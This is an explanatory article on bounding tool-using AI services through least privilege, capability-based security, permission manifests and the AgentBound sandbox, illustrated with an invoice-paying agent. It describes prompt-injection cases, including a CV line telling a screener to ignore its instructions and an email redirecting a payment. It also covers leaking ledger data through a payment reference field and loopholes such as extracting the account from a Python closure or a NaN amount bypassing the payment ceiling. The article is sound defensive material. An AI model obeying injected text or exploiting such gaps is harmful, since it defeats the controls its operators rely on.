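# Least privilege and capability-based security for AI services

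## What does it mean to bound an AI service by its access rights?

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave it its classic form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Capability-based security applies this principle by letting a program use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and carries the right to use it. Both ideas come from the operating-system research of the 1960s and 1970s. They matter to artificial intelligence because companies now connect language models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems.

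An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Suppose a company uses one to handle its suppliers' invoices. The service reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the company's ledger, and pays from one bank account. The job is narrow, but anyone can write to the mailbox, competitors would like to see the ledger, and the company may struggle to recover a wrong payment.

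### How a model acts on the world

A language model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests for outside software to perform an action. The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and the host (the program that runs the model) adds these descriptions to the model's input. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as a payment with a payee, an amount and an invoice number, the host runs the matching code and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates more text, which may contain another call. The invoice service might repeat this loop half a dozen times to pay one bill.

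*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines the event to be authorized as any request that passes through a model and makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. Looking up a ledger entry therefore counts as much as paying a bill. The consequences differ, but both require a check that the request falls within the access the user granted.

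Many developers now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which "MCP servers" offer tools that any compatible host can find and call. The review cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. The standard saves each developer from writing a separate connection to every mailbox or database, but it also makes it easy to add many tools to a host with very little thought about each one.

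When a model requests a payment, no money moves until the host runs the code. Between the request and the payment, a developer can place an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call according to a set of rules called the policy. The enforcement point can be in the host, in a gateway between the host and the tools, in the tool server, or in the system the tool acts on, here the bank.

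Where a check runs affects which calls it covers and what information it can use. A check in the host can consider the user's original request and the email the model has just processed, but it covers only the calls that go through that host. The bank's own check covers every route to the account, but the bank receives a token and a payment order and cannot tell which email led to them. Surapani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a separation of roles, since the component that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. They want access to be decided at each call rather than granted through one broad credential at the start. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of design principles already included this idea as "complete mediation", the rule that a system should check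 every access to every object.

### What the model tends to do and what it can touch

The company can limit its invoice service in two ways. Training and written instructions influence what the model tends to do. For example, it will usually pay only invoices that match the ledger because it has been instructed to. Access rights determine what the service can access, regardless of what the model outputs.

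Suppose the model makes the worst request it can, a transfer of the whole balance to a stranger. If the company relies only on the model's disposition, the host runs the transfer. If a rule at the enforcement point allows payments only to accounts on file, the host refuses, whatever led the model to make the request. Testers can judge the model's disposition only by sampling its behaviour, and their sample cannot include every message an attacker might send. An engineer can check an access rule by reading the policy and the code that applies it.

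Access rights limit what an AI service can do, but they don't make it good at its job. Within those limits, its behavior depends on its disposition. A service with perfect access rules can still misread an invoice or leave a supplier unpaid for a month.

The strongest practical reason to distrust a model's disposition is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads to steer it towards the attacker's aim. In an example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system treats the line as a command. The equivalent attack on the invoice service is an email saying that a supplier has changed banks and that the payment is urgent.

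In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. Its guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, contrasts the attack with an older one in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model offers no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre as saying that "there is only ever 'next token'".

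The NCSC describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that someone without those rights tricks into using them on their behalf. The NCSC bases this view on how the models work and gives no failure rate, but its practical advice does not depend on one. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC told organisations to limit the damage from a successful attack by controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

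### Permission, authority and ambient authority

The "privilege" in least privilege can mean either permission or authority. In *Paradigm Regained*, an analysis of access control, Miller and Shapiro found it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant, and thought the difference enormous. Permission is a right to act that a program holds directly. Authority includes every effect the program can cause, directly or through other programs it can call on. In their example, a program named Alice may read a system's password file and a program named Bob may not. If Alice is free to talk to Bob, and its code sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission.

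The invoice service shows how easily a service can end up able to do more than its permissions suggest. Suppose the company gives it no tool for sending email, so it has no permission to write to anyone outside the company. Its payment tool still has a free-text reference field that the payee can read. A model under an attacker's influence could copy a line of the ledger into that field on a legitimate payment. The service could therefore send information to outsiders, a few dozen characters at a time.

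Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways to work out how far a program's authority might extend. The first uses only the arrangement of permissions, meaning who may call whom. It treats every program as potentially hostile, so it can reliably rule out some kinds of access, but for the rest the answer is only "maybe". The second also uses knowledge of how some of the programs behave, which gives a tighter limit. For example, if Alice's code never forwards the password file, Bob cannot read it, even if the permissions alone would not rule that out.

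This distinction gives the phrase "bounded by its access rights" a fairly exact meaning for an AI service. Nobody can predict a language model's output for every input, so the analyst should treat the model as a program that might emit anything. The enforcement point is ordinary code that an engineer can read and test, so the analyst can rely on it. The bound on the service is everything that could happen if the model emitted any output at all and the enforcement point followed its code. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions of these notions in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, separating what a program can do now from what it could eventually do. They worked in a small model programming language, which is very different from an office mail system. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, such as a signal hidden in the timing of payments, so their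 kind of analysis gives no assurance against them.

Most computers in use do not come close to least authority because of ambient authority, which is the set of rights that a program has because of whose account it runs under and can use just by naming a resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open for worthy visitors. On Unix, for example, a program ordinarily asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account.

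How a program refers to things sets a floor under its rights. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another. In the first, the user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, and the `cp` program receives two names. To turn names into files it must be able to open anything the user might have named, so the least authority that will do for `cp` is all the user's authority over files. In the second, the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Here the command shell opens the two files and hands them over already open, so `cat` needs access to nothing else. (On a normal system it still runs with all the user's rights, but it could do this job without them.)

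An invoice service that runs under an accounts clerk's login has all of the clerk's access, just as `cp` has all the access of the user who runs it. The service can open any file the clerk can, including payroll, and the model only has to output the right name. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about where organisations keep their files, so guessable names are a poor barrier.

### Drexler's case for limits at the boundary

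The term "service" owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would more naturally take the form of many task-focused services than of one general agent with its own goals. He accepted that the inner workings of neural networks are opaque and thought it unwise to assume they would ever become transparent, but he argued that people could still limit such systems from outside.

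A system cannot perform a task that requires information it does not have. Inference lets a system do more with the information it receives, but a system that has never encountered a human language cannot reproduce an encyclopaedia article by reasoning from physics. Digital systems also keep memory physically separate from processing, so a developer can let a system complete one episode of work without letting it accumulate knowledge across episodes. Limits on the information entering a larger system apply throughout it, because a component cannot pass on information it lacks. This holds however the components encode their messages, so an overseer can rely on the limits without deciphering the messages.

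Drexler also argued that competing services have to deliver results with bounded time and resources, and that developers who optimise hard will therefore strip out off-task abilities, which take resources to build and run. He compared the resulting services to racing cars, which cannot carry a load of passengers, and buses, which will never set a speed record. He likewise expected an efficient translation system never to plan a route. He held that these considerations apply to any hardware, any kind of algorithm and any level of intelligence.

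Two of his other suggestions apply directly to tool calls. He argued that a system trained with access to an efficient external resource will tend not to develop the same ability internally, so an observer can identify when the system uses that ability. An overseer can also learn from the pattern of requests. A system that organises food production would be expected to call services for food preparation, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

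Drexler presented his list of control measures as options for the AI community to weigh as it gained experience, and said he was not claiming that any particular measure was necessary or sufficient.

### The objection from general-purpose models

Drexler's argument has a logical part and an economic part. The logical part is that a component cannot use or pass on what it never received. The economic part is a prediction, based on costs, that competition will remove abilities the task does not need. That prediction has held up poorly.

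When a good model is very expensive to train, developers do better to train one general model on a very broad body of text and adapt it cheaply to each task than to train a separate model for each. The model inside the invoice service can therefore also write software and persuasive letters to the bank, and translate Portuguese. The company did not ask for these abilities, but removing them would cost more than leaving them in. Because many services are built on a few base models, a flaw in one base model can also appear in all the models adapted from it. Large general models cost more to run, so developers have good reason to compress the model for a high-volume task such as translation, but nobody can count on the off-task abilities being absent.

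Drexler granted much of this in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown that a single general technology could provide very different ones. He still thought that his overall picture fitted well. Developers use further training and prompts to focus general models on particular roles, and he judged the resulting task focus to be flawed but bounded. He found it far from reassuring that a model able to imitate many sorts of people could readily act out the worst of them. He did not revise his argument about boundaries.

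He was right to leave it, but it now applies to less. His claim concerned information that is absent from a system's inputs in both training and use. A model trained on a large share of the public web lacks little general knowledge. It does lack today's ledger, the contents of the mailbox and the credential for the bank account, and these reach the service only through its tools. Further training and prompts act on the model's disposition, but so does an email carrying injected instructions. The tools are the part of the boundary that the company still fully controls.

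Excess access rights are also more dangerous when a model has general abilities. If a developer leaves a command line open to a narrow program that can only extract figures from invoices, the program cannot use it, and the excess right may do no harm for years. A general model can write commands fluently, so it could use the same right in error, or an attacker who has found a way to steer the model could exploit it.

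### Where the limits can go

A developer can narrow an AI service's rights at five levels as a tool call proceeds: the tools the model can see, each call, the arguments in the call, the data that comes back, and whatever the service delegates to other services.

| Level | A rule for the invoice service | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The model has three tools: read the supplier mailbox, look up a ledger entry, pay an invoice | Any misuse of those three |
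| Each call | One payment per invoice number, and none outside a scheduled run | A payment on a fresh but fraudulent invoice number |
| Arguments | Payee and amount must match an open ledger entry | An entry that a dishonest clerk put in the ledger |
| Data returned | A lookup returns one entry, and the mailbox tool returns only messages from suppliers on file | Hostile text from a supplier's hijacked account |
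| Delegation | A helper service that reads PDF files receives one file and no other rights | A false figure in the helper's answer |

Hiding a tool from the model takes the least effort of these measures and is the easiest to undo by accident. If the developer also supplies a general tool for running commands under the clerk's login, the model can use it to reach the bank's software and make payments without the payment tool. That one tool restores all the ambient authority that the other rules were meant to remove.

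For this service, most of the protection comes from restricting the arguments. A check can refuse any payee who is not on file, so the email about a new bank account cannot redirect a payment. Removing an argument altogether is better still. The company always pays from the same account, so the enforcement point can fill in that account itself and give the model no field in which to name another. The service is then in the same position as `cat` with its two open files.

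Limiting the data returned to a model protects secrets, since the model cannot leak a ledger entry it never received, and keeps out some hostile text. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which a service needs the right to read but which is also a source of an attacker's instructions. They conclude that an enforcement point must decide two things at each call: whether the user's delegation covers the action, and whether the content that prompted the action is entitled to prompt it. The second decision requires a record of each value's source, called its provenance, which is missing from a check that considers only the tool's name and arguments.

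In a well-formed system, rights shrink each time they are delegated. Security engineers call this attenuation, and the PDF helper above is an example. Surapani and colleagues warn that helper services may bring hidden prompts, separate memories and credentials of their own, any of which could let their authority drift from what was delegated.

Rules that judge calls one at a time also fail to limit total access, which the same review lists among the main unresolved problems. Each ledger lookup returns a single entry, as the policy requires, but after some thousands of lookups the service has read the whole ledger.

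## How does capability-based security confine a program?

The rules for the invoice service work only if the service cannot bypass the enforcement point to reach the bank or the ledger. A clerk's login provides many ways around it. Under capability-based security, a program starts with no access to anything outside itself, and whoever starts it gives it the references it needs.

Dennis and Van Horn described such a system in 1966, in a design for the supervisor (the controlling program) of a shared computer. Each process has a list of capabilities, which the supervisor protects. The process refers to a capability by its position in the list, much as a Unix program refers to an open file by a small number. A process can use any number, but the number can only refer to an entry in its own list. A program that starts a new process must supply that process's list. *Robust Composition* (Miller,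 2006), a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may be hostile to one another, treats this design as the ancestor of most later work.

The idea was well established by the early 1970s, and programmers later built operating systems on it, including KeyKOS. Miller's thesis restated it as the object-capability model and applied it in the programming language E and in CapDesk, a virus-resistant desktop.

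### Asking who is calling, or what the caller holds

Most systems control access with access control lists. Each resource has a list of the accounts that may use it. A ledger's list, for example, might let the clerk read and write but let the auditor only read. When a request arrives, the system looks up the caller's account on the list. A capability system checks whether the caller holds a reference to the ledger, not who the caller is.

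Lampson's 1971 access matrix is a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, and each cell records what the program may do to the resource. A column is an access control list, and a row is a list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues reject the common textbook view that the two are the same information in different notation. They call this equivalence a myth because the table records the rights at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing them. They also identify three practical differences between access control lists and capabilities.

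A capability both identifies the ledger and grants the right to use it, whereas a list-based system identifies the ledger by a name, such as a filename, and records the right to use it separately.

A list also has to identify callers by lasting names. Programs start and stop all the time, so designers tend to list user accounts instead. The ledger's list therefore does not distinguish the clerk from an invoice service that runs under the clerk's login. The company could create an account for the service, but every run would share it, and usually only an administrator can create accounts. In a capability system each running instance has its own rights, so two runs of the same service can hold different references.

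The third difference is who can change the rights. Someone who can edit one entry on a resource's list can usually edit all of them, while a program in a capability system can manage only the rights it holds. Miller and colleagues accept that the second and third differences come from how people had built systems up to 2003, not from the matrix itself.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

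*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows what can go wrong when a program receives the name of a resource separately from the right to use it. Its example, which Hardy called a "nearly true story", is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could give the name of a file to receive debugging output.
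2. The staff altered the compiler to record which language features people used, in a statistics file in the same directory.
3. So that the compiler could write this file, they gave it a licence to write to any file in its home directory.
4. The company's billing records were also in that directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
5. A user learned this name and supplied it as the name of the debugging file.
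6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the directory and opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler was allowed to write to the directory that held it. Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

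Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's rights for the debugging file and its own licence for the statistics file, but it could not specify which one it meant to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two. The engineers soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority and that some rights had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

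With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file from the start. The user supplies a reference to the debugging file instead of its name. The compiler writes statistics through one reference and debugging output through the other. A user who has no right to the billing file has no reference to it and cannot ask the compiler to write there, so the compiler needs no rule about directories.

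Hardy added that systems built this way were usually smaller than comparable list-based ones, but he gave no figures. He was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS.

The invoice service has the same weakness if its payment tool accepts a bank account number as text. An attacker can put their own account number in an email, and if the model passes it to the tool, the tool pays that account using the company's login. A language model cannot hold a capability because it only produces text, but the host can hold a list of payees for it, as the supervisor did for a process in Dennis and Van Horn's design. The model then requests payment to supplier 3 instead of giving an account number. An email cannot add an entry to the host's list, so it cannot direct a payment to an account that isn't on it.

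The model can still choose the wrong entry. Miller and colleagues point out that removing ambient authority makes a confused deputy avoidable but not impossible, because a program must also use each right only for the purpose it was given for. They compare a careless program to someone trying every key on a ring until a door opens. If a model has the numbers of forty suppliers while it processes one supplier's invoice, text in that invoice could cause it to pay a different supplier. The company can prevent this by starting a separate run for each invoice, with only one payee on the list. Ordinary code would have to choose that payee, for example from the purchase order number, before the model reads any of the supplier's text.

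### Four ways to obtain a reference

In Miller's model, an object is a piece of code together with the references it holds. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references, and a message can carry further references. Miller reserves the word "capability" for references to things other than plain data, because a program can obtain data, such as the number 7 or a password, by working it out.

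Miller lists every way in which one object can come to hold a reference to another.

| Way | What happens | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The object holds the reference when the system begins | The company's set-up program starts with references to the bank account and the ledger |
| Parenthood | An object that creates another receives the only reference to it | The set-up program creates a payment object, which nothing else can yet reach |
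| Endowment | A creator builds references that it already holds into the new object | The payment object comes into existence holding the reference to the bank account |
| Introduction | An object that holds references to two others sends one of them to the other in a message | The set-up program passes the payment object to the host that runs the model |

Miller sums up the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path of references links two groups of objects, neither group can ever gain access to the other. If a single object joins the groups, everything that passes between them depends on that object's code. In the invoice system, the host's only path to the bank runs through the payment object, so an engineer can work out what the host could do to the account by reading that object's code, without assuming anything about the model. An auditor can find everything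 the host might reach by following references outwards from it.

The rule holds only if the language or operating system closes every other route. C++ lets a program forge a reference by turning an ordinary integer into a pointer. Java lets unrelated objects share changeable static variables, so they can interact without holding references to each other. Java also has what Miller calls magic names. Code loaded by another program can obtain certain system classes by naming them, even if the loading program didn't mean to supply them, and some of those classes carry authority. In an AI service, a tool that runs commands under the clerk's login creates the same kind of loophole. Researchers have produced restricted versions of several languages to remove such loopholes, including Joe-E for Java.

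### A payment object with limits

A plain capability gives its holder complete and permanent access. If the set-up program gave the host its own reference to the bank account, the host could pay anyone any amount for as long as it ran. So the set-up program makes a new object that forwards only some requests to the account. In Python notation, it might look like this.

```python
def make_payer(account, suppliers, ceiling):
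    enabled = True
    left = ceiling

    def pay(number, amount):
        nonlocal left
        if not enabled or number not in suppliers:
            raise PermissionError
        if amount <= 0 or amount > left:
            raise PermissionError
        left -= amount
        account.transfer(suppliers[number], amount)

    def switch_off():
        nonlocal enabled
        enabled = False

    return pay, switch_off
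```

The set-up program calls `make_payer` with the account, a numbered list of suppliers and a ceiling of, say, £20,000. It receives two references, gives `pay` to the host and keeps `switch_off` for the finance manager. The host can now pay listed suppliers until the payments add up to £20,000. It holds no reference to the account, so it cannot make a transfer in any other way, and it cannot raise the ceiling or add a supplier. The code subtracts each payment before it sends the money, so a transfer that fails halfway still uses up part of the allowance, and a second attempt cannot spend that part again.

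Passing on `pay` instead of the account is called attenuation. The switch is a version of what Miller calls the caretaker, a technique Redell published in 1974. In Redell's version, a forwarding object passes every message to its target until someone turns it off. Suppose the host gives `pay` to a helper service, which gives it to another. The finance manager can use the switch to cut off all three at once without knowing who they are, because each holds only the forwarding object.

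Wrappers can also be stacked. The host might put its own forwarding object in front of `pay` to limit a helper to £500. The company's limit does not depend on the host's wrapper, and the host's wrapper still works if the company later changes its own. Miller gives a similar case, in which two parties build wrappers that combine correctly even though neither knows the other's rules.

This kind of forwarding object fails if its target hands out direct references. Suppose the ledger returns each entry as an object that links back to the ledger. The forwarder would pass that link through, and the host could keep using it after the forwarder was switched off. Miller's solution is the membrane, which wraps every reference that crosses it in either direction and switches off all the wrappers together. It doesn't wrap plain data, because data can't be taken back once it has been read. Switching off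 access to the ledger stops further lookups, but the figures the model has already read stay in its input.

Python does not enforce the object-capability model, because code that holds `pay` can inspect the function and extract `account` from it. This is harmless if the model can only ask the host to call `pay`. If the developer also lets the model run Python in the same process, the model can extract `account` and gain full access to the bank account.

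### What capabilities can and cannot do

Researchers argued for some twenty years that capability systems could not enforce important policies, and Miller and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to answer them. The critics' two main complaints were that nobody could stop a capability from spreading and that nobody could take one back.

The argument about spreading goes back to Boebert in 1984. He considered a system with two levels of secrecy, in which a high-level program may read low-level memory but must not write to it, since it could leak secrets that way. In his attack, a low-level program that holds a capability to write to the low-level memory stores a copy of the capability there. The high-level program reads the copy and can then use it to write secrets to that memory.

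Miller and colleagues accept the steps of Boebert's attack but reject its assumption that a program can pass capabilities wherever it can pass data. Nearly all capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate rights. If the high-level program has only the right to read data, it cannot use the stored capability. The attack works where a capability is just a string of bits, as in the Amoeba operating system. According to Miller and Shapiro, Boebert later called his paper "no more than an offhand remark", though others had cited it for years as proof.

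Wallach and colleagues raised a more practical objection in 1997. Two programs that can exchange references can share their rights without the system's involvement, so everyone must trust any code that receives a capability to protect it. Whoever sets up the programs can prevent this sharing by not giving them a channel to each other, so confinement is possible. The objection still applies when programs have to communicate, as an AI service and its helpers usually must.

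In Miller's account, whether a program can be confined depends on who sets it up. He imagines a customer who wants to run a calculator program from a manufacturer she does not trust. If the manufacturer supplies only code and the customer supplies all the references, the calculator can reach nothing she has not given it. If the manufacturer instead offers the calculator as a service on its own machine, she cannot tell what else it is connected to. Likewise, a company can confine a language model in this sense if it runs the model on its own computers. If it sends each request to a model provider, the ledger entries in those requests leave the company, and it cannot limit where they go next by controlling references on its own side.

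Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible", although Redell had published a way to revoke access 27 years earlier. Miller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether revocation is judged by permissions or by authority. After the finance manager turns off the payment object, the host still holds its reference to it, so its permissions are unchanged, but it no longer has the authority to make a payment.

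Miller and colleagues also think the critics had a different kind of system in mind, in which capabilities behave like keys. A person can copy a key and give the copy to anyone, and a lock cannot hold keys of its own. The table compares both kinds of system with access control lists.

| | Access control lists | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource also convey the right to use it? | No | No | Yes |
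| Must a program select the right it is using? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must a program already have access to the recipient before it can pass on a right? | Not specified | No | Yes |
| Can another program stand in for the resource, as a forwarding object does? | Not specified | No | Yes |

With keys, both complaints are correct. Miller and colleagues defend the word "myth" because all the major capability systems used object references, so part of the dispute is over the meaning of "capability". For someone building an AI service, it is more useful to know which column describes their system. A token that works for whoever presents it over a network belongs with the keys, even if its maker calls it a capability. The distinction was still in use in 2026, when Miller separated the model of access control from the technology that implements it in the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems*.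 In the same thread, Alan Karp noted that forwarding objects are an option in any capability system.

Object capabilities still have limits. Miller concedes that, between machines that do not trust each other, a program can give another all its secret keys, and the recipient can then impersonate it in every way. He argues that no other method of access control can prevent this either. Wrappers also make audits harder. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a given object. For the company's bank account, the list would include the payment object but omit the host, which decides when to pay. Miller and Shapiro observe that a careful programmer can make such a list useless just by following good practice. The company could get the missing information by having the payment object record every request.

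### What the guarantee rests on

This confinement assumes that the layer underneath, such as the operating system, works correctly. If a fault in the operating system lets one process write into another's memory, the host can alter the payment object or take the reference to the bank that the object holds, and the rules about references no longer confine the host.

The best evidence that people can build such a layer without faults comes from seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that controls access with capabilities. A computer-checked mathematical proof of functional correctness shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. For some configurations, another such proof extends this to the binary code that the processor runs, and others show that a program cannot change data or learn other programs' information without authorisation, or interfere with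 their access to resources.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since the team completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. This is the project's own record, but it is more convincing because the project also reports, on the same page, defects in code that the proofs do not cover. The team has found some in mature but unverified versions of the kernel, such as the one for several processor cores, and small ones in every kind of unproved code in the verified versions.

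The developers set out what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct use of hardware |
| Hardware works | Nobody has tampered with it, it matches the formal model, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| Cache and address-translation management is correct | These functions have no effect on the kernel's behaviour |
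| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that run before the kernel reaches its first consistent state |
| The conditions on the kernel's own use of virtual memory are complete | People drew up these conditions, and the proof checker cannot detect a missing one |
| Other devices leave memory alone | Devices that access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave |
| The hardware model includes every channel for information | This applies only to the confidentiality proof, and the developers know it to be false, since timing channels fall outside the model |

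They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker has checked this proof correctly, and they consider either failure very unlikely. Klein (2009) had to assume that the compiler was correct as well, but the team no longer needs that assumption on processors where it has verified the binary code.

The assumption about devices matters most for a company that runs its own model. Large models normally run on graphics processors, which read and write memory directly. The seL4 developers state that drivers for such devices must also be formally verified for the kernel's proof to hold. If a system used seL4 with an ordinary graphics driver, a flaw in that driver could let the processor bypass the kernel's protections.

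The proofs also depend on how the company sets the system up. Integrity holds only if nobody has given isolated components write access to each other, and the kernel enforces whatever distribution of rights it is given, even a careless one. On some configurations, the developers offer a language for describing the intended distribution of rights and a program that sets the system up to match it, also with a proof.

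None of this covers the payment object, which is an ordinary program running on top of the kernel. The version above has a bug if the host accepts amounts as floating-point numbers, because the model can then send the special value "not a number". In Python, checking whether that value is greater than, less than or equal to a number always returns false, so neither check on the amount rejects it. Subtracting it then turns the remaining allowance into "not a number" too. The bank would presumably reject that transfer, but afterwards the ceiling check would allow a payment of any size to a listed supplier, even with the kernel working exactly as its developers had proved. Adding one line that rejects anything other than a whole number of pence fixes the bug.

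## What can a permission manifest guarantee about an AI tool?

The company wrote the few lines of code in the invoice service's payment object and can check them, but the mailbox reader is more likely to be an MCP server that someone else wrote. Such servers often run as ordinary programs on the user's machine and inherit the rights of the host that started them. If the host runs under the clerk's login, a hostile mail reader can open the payroll files without any request from the model.

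A permission manifest is a file that declares which resources a program may use. It can list the folders the program reads or writes, the network destinations it contacts, the devices it operates, and the environment variables it reads (settings, often including passwords, that the operating system hands to a program). The manifest limits the program only when other software enforces it by starting the program with no access and granting only what the manifest lists. If the enforcing software works, a mail reader whose manifest omits the payroll files cannot reach them, regardless of who wrote the mail reader or what its model has read. The manifest gives no assurance about what the tool does with the resources it lists.

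### Lessons from Android

Every Android app comes with a manifest. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) described how phones enforced it at the time. Each app ran under its own low-privilege account and could open only its own files. To read the contacts, it had to go through a separate system process, which checked whether the app held that permission. The check had to be there because an app could bypass any check in its own process. For internet access, Android put the app in a Linux group with the right to open connections, and the kernel blocked connections from programs outside the group.

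The researchers also built a tool, Stowaway, to check whether apps declared the right permissions. It identified the system functions an app called and compared the permissions they needed with the manifest. About a third of 940 apps requested more permissions than they used, and more than half of those requested only one extra. The researchers attributed this more to developers' confusion than to deliberate over-requesting. Android's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 functions, while their own testing found 1,259 functions that required permissions. They did note one incentive to request extra permissions early, since an update that added permissions would not install automatically.

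Developers also commonly requested unnecessary permissions because they misunderstood how apps work together. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture, and an app can do that without the permission. Even a correct manifest would therefore not have shown that these apps could get photos.

*DPerm* (2017) found that apps on Android 6 still often declared permissions they did not use, although the move to asking for permissions while an app runs had given developers a reason to review their lists. In two of the Chinese app markets covered by *Beyond Google Play* (2018), more than 95% of apps requested at least one permission they did not use. A later survey, *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), partly attributes over-declaration to developers who leave obsolete permissions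 in place and to development tools that do not require their removal.

Users were a weak check on the permissions that apps requested. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The warnings had some effect, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

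The permissions were also coarse. An internet radio app that needed a single web address had to ask for access to the whole network.

### AgentBound's manifest and the software that enforces it

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) adapted Android's permission model to MCP servers. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature, matched each to Android permissions, dropped or merged those that made little sense on a desktop computer, and added some for environment variables, running processes and the clipboard. They call the resulting entries capabilities, but the entries are names on a list, not unforgeable references, so they are permissions in the sense used here.

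| Group | Examples of what a server can declare |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write or delete files |
| System | Read or set environment variables, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth |
| Devices | Use the camera, microphone or speaker, capture the screen |
| Other | Read the location or the clipboard, post notifications |

The manifest is a JSON file with a short description in English and a list of permissions. The permissions are general, so the user narrows them when the server starts, for example by limiting file reading to one folder or network access to one site. If the agent asks for something outside the manifest, such as an environment variable when the manifest lists none, the engine aborts the run. A developer can write fixed details into the manifest, but the user has to approve details that change from run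 to run.

The enforcement engine, AgentBox, runs each server in its own Docker container, an isolated environment that shares the machine's operating-system kernel. The container starts with no privileges. AgentBox gives it access to only the approved folders and environment variables, and controls its network access with a firewall. The server's code does not change.

AgentBox installs the server's package from a public registry before it closes the network, so hostile code that runs during installation could still send data out. It then looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and allows connections to those, so the firewall cannot distinguish two websites that share an address or two pages on one site. The container offers all-or-nothing access to the camera and microphone. Finer control of the camera, microphone, clipboard and notifications would need a companion program that Bühler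 and colleagues have not built.

The manifest's protection also depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, neither of which has been formally verified the way seL4 has. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in Docker can bypass the manifest's restrictions entirely.

Running a server in the container adds little delay. Across five servers and two machines, the container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time, a delay that normally occurs once per session. Reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page each took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, far less time than a language model takes to produce a single response.

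### A manifest for the mail reader

The invoice service's mail reader needs to connect to the company's mail provider and use a token that opens the supplier mailbox. The manifest below uses AgentBound's permission names in a simplified layout.

```json
{
  "description": "Reads messages in the supplier mailbox",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
  ],
  "limits": {
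    "mcp.ac.network.client": ["mail.example.com"],
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read": ["MAILBOX_TOKEN"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the model requests all messages received since yesterday. The host passes the request to the server in its container. The server reads `MAILBOX_TOKEN`, the only variable the engine gives it, and connects to `mail.example.com`. The firewall's list includes that address, so the connection succeeds and the messages come back.

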